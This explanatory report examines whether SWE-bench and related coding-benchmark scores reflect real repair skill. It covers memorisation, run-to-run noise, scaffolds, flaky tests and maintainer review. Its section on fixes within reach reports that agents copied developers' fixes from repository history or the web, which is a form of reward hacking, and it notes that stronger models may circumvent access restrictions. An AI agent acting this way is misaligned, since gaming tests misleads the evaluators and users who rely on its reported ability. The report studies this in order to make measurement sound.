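These scores leave much more room for improvement than the 97% on SWE-bench Verified. However, Vonk (2026) points out in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* that Anthropic measured the figures in its launch table itself.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol eight days later and also used FrontierCode 2.0. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

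The effort setting complicates comparisons between companies. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode at "Xhigh", while Gemini 4 Carbon ran at "Medium". At "High", Fable 5.2 scored 45.3% at an average cost of $6.72 per task, almost the same score as Claude Opus 5.5, which achieved 45.5% for $12.82. At "Max", the most expensive setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at "Xhigh". Moving from "High" to "Xhigh" raised Fable 5.2's score by 3.8 points, more than twice the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

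## Answers remembered or looked up

An agent can pass a task without working out the fix. It may remember the developers' fix from training, or find it on the web or in the benchmark's own files while it works. The patch may be correct in both cases, so the tests cannot detect this. The score then overstates how well the agent would do on bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

### OpenAI's memory probe

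In February 2026, OpenAI published an experiment on how much of SWE-bench Verified models had memorized, along with its audit of the benchmark's tests. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models: GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 had the task's ID, the issue, the reference patch and the hidden tests, and up to 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out details. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the tested model's answer contained, from "none" to "strong". For the "strong" cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much.

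All three models reproduced details of some tasks from memory. Gemini received only the ID of django-11099 and replied with the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment and some code that a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, had deleted. The quotation is weaker evidence of memorization, because the deleted code was in Astropy before the fix and GPT-5's prompt described the change.

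In django-11451, Django's login function should not query the database when it has no username. GPT-5.2 received the task's ID and part of the issue's title. It named the correct file and function and proposed these lines:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The developers added the same two lines, and the prompt had not mentioned the password. OpenAI describes this as the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before a step that looks for the username under another label, such as `email`, and the developers put them after it. If a program passed an email address under that label, GPT-5.2's version would find no username and refuse the login. GPT-5.2 was answering from memory, and an agent with the file open might have noticed the problem.

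The experiment shows that the models remember some fixes, but not how many, because OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks rated "strong". It also does not show how often memory affects a score, because GPT-5 had the answer key and 15 turns to find traces of it, and an ordinary repair prompt might never bring out the same details.

### Memory and over-strict tests

Memory matters most when a test requires something the issue does not mention. In django-14725, a user wants a set of web forms that can edit existing records but not create new ones. The hidden tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, but the issue never gives that name. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that there was an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". The developers had introduced it in Django 4.1.

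GPT-5.2 seems to have known this from Django's release notes, which announce the changes in each version. Removing every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would therefore have left the answer in. A company would have to remove Django's later documentation too, which would make the model less useful to anyone working with Django.

An invented example shows how memory and strict tests reinforce each other. Two models attempt 100 tasks, 16 of which have tests that require a name the task doesn't state. That is roughly the share of flawed tasks that OpenAI found in Verified. Each model writes a working fix for 75 tasks, including 12 of the 16 that require an unstated name and 63 with fair tests. One model has to guess the names and gets 3 of the 12 right. The other remembers more of the projects' later code and gets 9 right.

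| | Fair tests | Unfair tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses | 63 | 3 | 66% |
| Model that remembers | 63 | 9 | 72% |

Both models would score 75% if all the tests were fair, so the six-point gap does not reflect a difference in repair skill. Correcting the tests would remove part of the advantage that comes from memory, even if the models remembered just as much.

### Naming the file from the issue alone

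Researchers outside the AI companies cannot inspect the training data, so they look for answers that a model should not be able to give. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a repository's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed to change. The models could not see the code or a list of files. OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76% of the tasks in Verified.

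Liang and colleagues compared SWE-bench Verified with three other sets of issues: other SWE-bench tasks, mostly newer issues from the same repositories, and issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch. The table gives the ten models' average, calculated from the paper's charts. The last column excludes issues that mention a file path or an import statement.

| Source of the issues | Issues | Correct file named | Without path clues |
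|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 217 | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Other popular repositories | 245 | 50.4% | 37.4% |

The models did much better on old SWE-bench issues than on newer ones from the same projects. Their average on the newer issues was almost the same as on issues from other projects. This suggests that they remembered particular issues or fixes, since knowing the projects unusually well should have helped them on the newer issues too.

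Other explanations are possible. Projects move and rename files, so a model trained on older code may give an outdated path for a newer issue. Nearly half of Verified comes from Django, and a different mix of projects among the newer issues could also lower the average. The slightly higher scores on Verified than on the rest of SWE-bench are even less informative, because OpenAI's reviewers had removed the vaguest issues from Verified.

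Liang and colleagues also showed eight of the models the code just before each edited passage, but not the issue, and asked them to continue it. The models reproduced at least one passage of the fix exactly in between 11.7% (o3-mini) and 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of the tasks. Some of these matches are probably good guesses, because many fixes in Verified are only a line or two long. The researchers did not run this test on newer tasks, which would have shown how often a model matches a fix by chance.

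A second study found an even larger gap. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, tested two Claude models on Verified, on BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects, and on recent issues from the benchmark SWE-rebench. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| The model received | Counted as correct | Verified | SWE-rebench, January 2025 | BeetleBox |
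|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Every changed file | 65% | 17% | 12% |
| Issue | At least one changed file | 73% | 35% | 43% |
| Issue and file names | Every changed file | 76% | 43% | 21% |
| Issue and file names | At least one changed file | 84% | 87% | 69% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the top row, where the score on Verified is more than five times that on BeetleBox. But in that row the model must name every changed file, which is easier on Verified because most fixes there change only one. When one correct file is enough, the score on Verified is less than twice that on BeetleBox.

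The bottom row also weakens the case that the model memorised fixes. With a list of file names, the model did as well on the new SWE-rebench issues as on Verified. Its advantage on Verified without the list may therefore have come largely from knowing which files those projects contain. A model can learn that from Django's code without seeing the fix for a particular bug.

### How many points does familiarity add?

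The studies of file names show that models know a lot about SWE-bench, but they don't show how many more tasks models resolve because of that knowledge, since a model might remember a fix that it could easily have worked out. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects in Verified and had mini-SWE-agent attempt the same tasks again to measure the effect on scores.

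They reworded the issues and renamed the projects' files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered the functions in the files that needed fixing and rewrote the code around each bug without changing its behaviour. The original tests confirmed that the reordered and rewritten code still had the bug and that everything else worked.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Change in points |
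|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks for which Chen and colleagues had found the strongest signs of memorisation, which may be why its score fell the most. For the other three models, the new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0.

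Most of the extra work went into finding the code. In one Django task, the agent took 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same patch both times.

The disguise could also make a task harder for a model with no memory of the project. "Ledger" is a poor name for a database query, and Haroon and colleagues found that misleading names cause models to miss faults they had found before. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4 mini. The model resolved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the new names alone did not make the tasks much harder.

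However, 17.27% is only 19 tasks. On Verified, GPT-5.4 mini lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportional loss here would have been four or five tasks, which random variation could mask. The losses of 6 to 14 points are the most direct estimate of how much familiarity helps, but they combine the effects of memory of the fixes, ordinary knowledge of the projects and perhaps some confusion over the new names.

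### Fixes within the agent's reach

An agent that hasn't memorized a fix may still be able to look it up. Some benchmark containers held the repository's later history, including the developers' fix, and some agents found the fix there and copied it.

In the SWE-bench Pro review that produced its estimates of wrong test verdicts, Datacurve also looked for runs in which the agent took the fix from the repository's history. According to VentureBeat, a language model flagged more than 12% of the runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The flagged runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The share flagged was around 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

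Datacurve reviewed only about 90 runs per model, so 12% is about 11 runs. It is also unclear exactly what the higher percentages measure. AI Engineer's summary of the talk by Datacurve's James Shi describes the 25% and 18% figures as the frequency of attempts to use the history, whether or not they succeeded.

In a larger review for the code-editor company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. A language model judged that the agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and in the repository's history in 9%. In total, 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix.

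Jain then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the benchmarks again. SWE-bench Multilingual is a related benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model.

| Benchmark | Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
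| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 gained far fewer points on Pro from looking up fixes than the number of fixes it copied would suggest. If 63% of its successes involved a retrieved fix, those successes account for about 55 of its 87.1 points, but its score fell by only 14.1 points when it could no longer look fixes up. It could apparently have repaired about three-quarters of those bugs without help. Models may also be able to repair many of the bugs whose fixes they have memorised, so the share of tasks that a model remembers is a poor guide to how much its score is inflated.

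Some of the 14.1 points may reflect the loss of ordinary help, such as online documentation. Jain also saw more attempts to look up the fix when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Cursor has a reason to criticise public benchmarks because it promotes its own private one, but its own model lost the most on Pro.

SWE-bench's maintainers have removed the later history from their containers, and they did further clean-up in early 2026. For SWE-bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, made a corrected copy that hides the history and blocks access to GitHub. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that the official versions in Harbor, the testing framework it used, may still have the problem, and that stronger models may find ways around the corrected copy's restrictions. Removing the history also doesn't stop agents from searching the web,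 where Claude Opus 4.8 found most of its answers.

### Fresh issues

A model cannot remember a fix that developers wrote after its training ended. *SWE-rebench* (2025) introduced a benchmark that collects new tasks automatically and runs every model in the same simple scaffold. In the same month, *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, which also adds tasks continuously and uses an agent to build the containers. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SWE-bench-Live has 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, compared with 12 repositories in SWE-bench.

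Scores on fresh tasks are much lower. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 mini resolved 46.8% of Verified but only 17.3% of the SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026. Memory probably explains only part of that 30-point gap, since disguising the projects in Verified lowered the same model's score by 11 points. The fresh tasks may be harder, and automatic collection may let in more vague issues and unfair tests than OpenAI's human review did.

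A better test of whether a model remembers answers would compare its scores on tasks from just before and just after its training cut-off, collected in the same way. A sudden drop in scores at the cut-off would be hard to explain by harder tasks. Jimenez and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023, but it was too small to settle the question.

Fresh tasks also go out of date once a newer model has trained on them. They then have the same weakness as Defects4J, whose fixes have been public for years. Even before then, their fixes are already published, so an agent with internet access may be able to look them up. DeepSWE avoids this problem by using newly written tasks.

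### Private code

Tasks built on code that was never public offer stronger protection against agents remembering or looking up the answers. On Scale AI's leaderboards for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark by Deng and colleagues, the best scores in September 2026 were 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private commercial tasks.

This gap may only mean that the private tasks are harder, so the change over time is more informative. When Scale AI released the benchmark a year earlier, the best model resolved 17.8% of the commercial tasks. Remembered fixes probably don't explain the rise of almost 34 points since then, because the models should never have seen this code. Better scaffolds and looser limits on the runs may have contributed, but the rise is still good evidence that agents have become much better at repair.

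Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a newer benchmark built from companies' private code. In one task, an agent has to correct a billing system so that each business charges the right tax. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score, 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 16.2% of Real-SWE, compared with 96.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

That contrast does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol had memorised Verified, because the Real-SWE tasks are larger and often involve several services. Real-SWE also has only ten tasks. Each model attempted every task eight times, so Fable 5.1's lead over Astra is four runs out of 80.

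Private benchmarks are also harder to check, because outsiders cannot read the tasks and tests. Ganhotra makes this complaint about the AI companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5, for example, lists a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing the tasks or how OpenAI vetted them.

### Memorisation screens

AI companies now acknowledge memorisation in footnotes to their scores. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro partly because its probe had found fewer and milder cases there, but only two months later it put such a note beside GPT-5.5's score on Pro. Ganhotra points out that Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its memorisation screens flag some problems in Verified, Pro and Multilingual.

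*Benchmark Contamination* describes Anthropic's screen, in which a Claude model compares each patch with the reference patch and estimates the probability that the model that wrote the patch had memorised the answer. Identical code and distinctive comments raise the estimate, while similarities that any competent programmer would produce do not count. A separate program looks for comments copied word for word.

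Anthropic used this screen for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and removed a problem from every model's score if the screen flagged any model's patch for it. With a threshold of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. This is reasonable evidence that copied fixes do not explain most of that lead.

The screen detects only memory that leaves a trace in the text of the patch, so its result is much weaker evidence about either model's true score. A model could remember which file to edit, or the idea behind a fix, and still write different code. On django-14725, every passing patch has to contain the name `edit_only`, so its presence doesn't show whether a model remembered or guessed it. OpenAI could tell that GPT-5.2 had remembered the name only because the Django version appeared in its reasoning.

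## Same model, different score: repeated runs, scaffolds and machines

An agent's benchmark score can rise or fall by several points when it is run again with nothing changed. A different scaffold, memory allowance or time limit can also change the score, and many leaderboard gaps are no larger than these effects.

### Ten runs of the same agent

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between runs. The three models tested were Qwen3-32B, Devstral-2, and DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training in coding (unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark). Each model ran in two scaffolds and at two temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. Ten runs of each of the 12 combinations on all 500 tasks produced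 60,000 trajectories.

For each combination of model and scaffold, the best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. Qwen3-32B, for example, averaged 23.9% in one scaffold, with single runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. A researcher who ran it once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a gain of five points. The standard deviation, which measures how far single runs typically fall from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

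Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Rounding in a model's arithmetic depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which token is most likely. Zero temperature also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold.

Two runs on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median divergence came at the fifth token at the usual temperature and at the 56th token at temperature 0. Each token depends on the text before it, so a small difference can grow.

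In the task django-9296, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and resolved the task. This difference in wording may not have caused the first run's failure, because the runs could diverge again at every later step.

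None of these models averaged more than 64%, but stronger models' scores also vary between runs. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports three runs each for nine newer models on SWE-bench Verified, with standard deviations from 0.8 to 3.5 points, though three runs give only a rough estimate of each.

### Chance in the runs and chance in the tasks

A score also depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. The standard error describes how far a score typically falls from the one the agent would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a share *p* resolved in a single run of *N* tasks, it is:

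standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *N*)

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. For a score of 70% on 113 tasks, the size of DeepSWE, the standard error is about 4.3 points and the interval runs from about 62% to 78%.

Two hypothetical agents show how error from the choice of tasks differs from variation between runs. The steady agent resolves the same 400 of 500 tasks in every run, so its standard error of 1.8 points comes entirely from the choice of tasks. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of resolving each task. Its standard error is also 1.8 points, but it comes entirely from chance during the runs, and averaging many runs would shrink it towards zero.

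Real agents are in between. With the simpler scaffold, Devstral-2 resolved 63.5% of the tasks, for which the formula gives an error of 2.2 points. The standard deviation between its runs was 1.1 points, so the choice of tasks accounts for about 1.9 points (the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total). Averaging ten runs would therefore reduce the error only from 2.2 to 1.9 points. According to Epoch AI, the confidence interval in DeepSWE's leaderboard data covers only the variation between runs.

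### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, much of the error from the choice of tasks cancels out, because an easy set raises both scores. Suppose one agent resolves 400 of 500 tasks and another resolves 385, a gap of three percentage points. If they attempted different tasks, the standard error of the gap would be 2.6 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

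A paired comparison uses only the tasks on which the two agents' results differ. If the first agent alone resolves 30 tasks and the second alone resolves 15, the standard error of the gap between their scores is 1.3 points. The gap is more than twice that, which would rarely happen by chance. Without pairing, each agent would need nearly four times as many tasks for the same precision.

Pairing saves fewer tasks when the agents are less alike. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared every pair of models on several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. When two models were compared task by task, the error in the gap between their scores was usually about the same as the error in one model's score, so pairing typically halves the number of tasks needed.

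Repeated runs also make small improvements easier to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement requires two runs per agent for a five-point gain, nine for a two-point gain and 36 for a one-point gain. This calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so even 36 runs could not show that the better agent would also lead on other tasks.

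### Success over several attempts

Running an agent several times also shows how consistent it is. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all *k* succeed is pass^k. If an agent resolves a task with probability *p* and the attempts are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

pass^k = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

For an agent that resolves a task 80% of the time, four attempts give pass@4 = 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8% and pass^4 = 0.8⁴ = 41.0%. A benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks, so it cannot be worked out from the overall score alone. The two invented agents have the same pass@1 but very different results over four attempts:

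| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always resolves the same 400 tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic: 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.8% | 41.0% |

pass@k suits a setting where someone can recognise a good patch, such as a developer choosing among several proposals. It overstates what a user gets if nobody can tell which attempt worked. Agentless, for instance, sometimes wrote a passing patch but submitted a different one. pass^k suits an agent that handles the same kind of job repeatedly without anyone checking each result.

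Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, in its better scaffold, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The choice of measure can change a ranking. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Qwen3.6 27B scores higher than Qwen3.5 27B on SWE-bench Pro with one attempt (51.4% to 47.4%) but lower with two (58.5% to 66.1%).

### How much the scaffold matters

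On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, containers and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. It reran key models and reported that they did significantly better. Its change log doesn't give before-and-after scores, and all three changes were made together, so the scaffold's share of the gain is unknown. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching the scaffold alone changes GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A gu-log blog post, *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), gives GPT-5.1 68% in Epoch AI's scaffold, compared with OpenAI's reported 76.3%. The post attributes the whole gap to the scaffold, but the tests may have differed in other ways.

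Few scaffold comparisons include a repeat run to show how much of the gap is chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) included one. They ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent and two full coding products, Claude Code and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks of Verified, changing the scaffold changed the pass-or-fail result on 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

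A second study, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), used a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in October 2026 after repairing or removing 480 of the 731 public tasks. The study ran three models on the corrected version's 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and another scaffold, Pi. The table combines its results with some of Liu and Han's.

| Model | Tasks | Lowest score | Highest score |
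|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 642 from Pro V2 | 95.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 96.6% (Pi) |
| Kimi K3 | 642 from Pro V2 | 96.0% (Pi) | 97.7% (OpenCode) |
| Inkling | 642 from Pro V2 | 84.1% (Pi) | 91.6% (OpenCode) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 from Verified | 93.1% (mini-SWE-agent) | 95.1% (Claude Code) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 445 from Verified | 70.1% (OpenCode) | 79.3% (mini-SWE-agent) |

The scaffold made little difference to the strongest models, and no scaffold was best for all of them. OpenCode did badly with Qwen3.8-27B but scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks. OpenCode probably did badly with Qwen3.8-27B partly because it does not prompt a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. Reaching that limit ended 34 of its attempts with Qwen3.8-27B, and 33 of them failed.

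A scaffold affects scores more when it suits the model or the conditions poorly. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of text at a time. With a scaffold that shortened old command outputs and intervened when work stalled, the model resolved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini scored 54% on 50 tasks from Verified with SWE-agent and 6% with a general-purpose scaffold.

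A statistically significant difference in one run can disappear when another run is included. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and Han's three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run on the larger set of tasks. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Costs differed more reliably. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in the most expensive scaffold as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks resolved.

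### Memory and time limits

An agent installs software and runs tests as it works, so the computer it runs on can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of varied command-line tasks. Anthropic ran the same model and scaffold under six resource settings. The strictest stopped any container that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even briefly, and the loosest had no cap.

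Removing the cap raised the score by six points. Increasing resources to three times the recommended level cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost four points as agents used methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models started by installing large software libraries, which used up a small allowance before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less.

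The effect on SWE-bench was smaller. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic advises being sceptical of any lead below three points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings.

Time limits can matter more. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench with corrected versions of some tasks and up to four hours per task, about four times the usual limit. It scored 92.1%. Its score under the standard limits was 82%, according to Context Studios' *Mythos at 92.1%*. With the same changes, GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a summary of the results. The task corrections may explain part of each model's gain.

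On SWE-bench Pro V2, a 50-minute limit had less effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 of 642 runs, but 65 of those passed with the patch in place at the deadline. More time could have added at most 13 tasks, or two percentage points.

### Tests that fail at random

Some tests, which programmers call flaky, give different results on the same code. They may depend on the order in which parts of a program finish, a random number or a slow website. Flaky tests are a particular problem for SWE-bench because a patch has to pass every test. If a task has 52 tests and each fails at random once in a thousand runs, a correct patch will fail about 5% of the time.

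The grading program can also cause failures. Dan and colleagues found that SWE-bench Pro's grading program ran the whole repository's tests for Go tasks, which sometimes exhausted the memory. For some Python tasks, it started up to 128 test processes at once and crashed. They also removed 16 tasks that required every test in a file to pass, because one unrelated or flaky test could cause a correct patch to be marked wrong.

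Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 Verified tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. Some have tests that need internet access, which Epoch AI blocks to prevent cheating, and others need software versions that conflict with the project's code. These problems can make a test fail every time, so not all 16 are flaky in the strict sense.

Leaving them out usually changes little. GPT-5 mini's score on SWE-bench's own leaderboard would fall from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible change is 3.2 points, for a model that resolves all 484 remaining tasks and none of those left out. But different groups leave out different tasks. Liu and Han, for example, dropped eight that need a web service.

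### What a score report needs

A reader can compare two published scores only if both reports state:

- the exact model, its effort setting, and the version and prompt of the scaffold
- which tasks the testers ran, how many times, and whether the agent chose among several patches
- the limits on time, tokens and internet access
- the memory guaranteed to each container and the level at which the system stops it, which Anthropic recommends setting separately
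- whether timeouts and infrastructure errors count as failures (DeepSWE's leaderboard counts timeouts but excludes infrastructure errors, while SWE-bench keeps tasks with errors in the total)
- a confidence interval, and whether it covers the runs, the choice of tasks or both

Reports should also include the verdict on every task in every run. A reader who has only the totals cannot make a paired comparison and would need many more tasks to detect the same difference.

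## Would maintainers accept the patches?

Maintainers may object to a patch that passes the tests because it duplicates existing code, ignores the project's conventions or fixes only part of the problem. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had maintainers review agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified. It reported in March that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests.

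### METR's review

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified. Epoch AI had already run five models on those tasks: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the resulting patches. The main results are based on the 265 that had passed the tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, to check for false rejects.

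METR deleted any debugging files the agent had left behind, then uploaded each patch to a private copy of the old repository. The maintainers read the patches on GitHub, as they would any pull request, and either accepted them or requested changes. They gave the main reason for each rejection and rated how close each patch was to being mergeable.

METR told the maintainers that some patches came from people, but not which ones came from agents. A maintainer might still have recognised a fix that was already in the project, or noticed an agent's habits of style. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks on such old code, so METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. Nobody had told the agents to write tests, so METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing ones, which favoured the agents.

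Maintainers sometimes reject good patches. To estimate how often, METR included 47 reference patches in the review, all of which the projects had merged long before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. On average, they rated the reference patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections were probably minor.

METR then divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted an agent's patches for 34% of the tasks, for example, its adjusted score would be 34/68 = 50%. A patch that failed the tests counted as rejected.

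### How many patches the maintainers accepted

On average, the test-based score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted one. Those two gaps imply the following averages:

| Outcome | Share of all tasks | Share of test-passing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by a maintainer | 23% | 40% |
| Accepted, after adjustment | 34% | 58% |

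So maintainers rejected about 60% of the passing patches, and the adjustment reduces this to about 42%, a little less than METR's "roughly half".

The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large throughout that range.

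The gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect either stricter project standards or METR's recruitment of a stricter reviewer.

METR's method assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. Among the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, METR found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Correcting for it barely changed the results. One in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and METR did not choose these patches at random, so the finding does not contradict OpenAI's audit, which found serious flaws in at least 16% of Verified's tasks.

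### Why they rejected patches

The maintainers chose among three main reasons, which differ in how far better tests could help:

| Reason | What the maintainer found | Could better tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch does not fix the issue, or has bugs | Yes, if they include the right input |
| Breaks other code | The patch damages something unrelated | Often, if the grader runs the whole project's tests |
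| Code quality | The code is wordy or ignores the project's standards | Mostly not, though automatic style checks catch some of it |

The patch for django-11276 that broke links in web pages belongs in the first or second row, and one extra test exposes the fault. SWE-agent's patch for the Requests bug, which duplicated one of the library's own functions, might belong in the third row.

The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found faults in the core functionality of more of its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them, and maintainers objected only to their quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

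Better tests would probably catch only some of the passing patches that maintainers would reject. Studies that added tests to Verified suggest that at least one in ten passing patches is wrong, well below the 42% that maintainers would reject. However, maintainers may notice bugs that the added tests miss.

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) found similar results on 18 much larger tasks from two open-source projects, with METR's own staff as reviewers. Agents often wrote working code that couldn't be used without changes because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written.

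Both studies judged first drafts. A human contributor usually revises a patch after getting comments, but the agents in the 2026 study had no chance to do so. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the problems.

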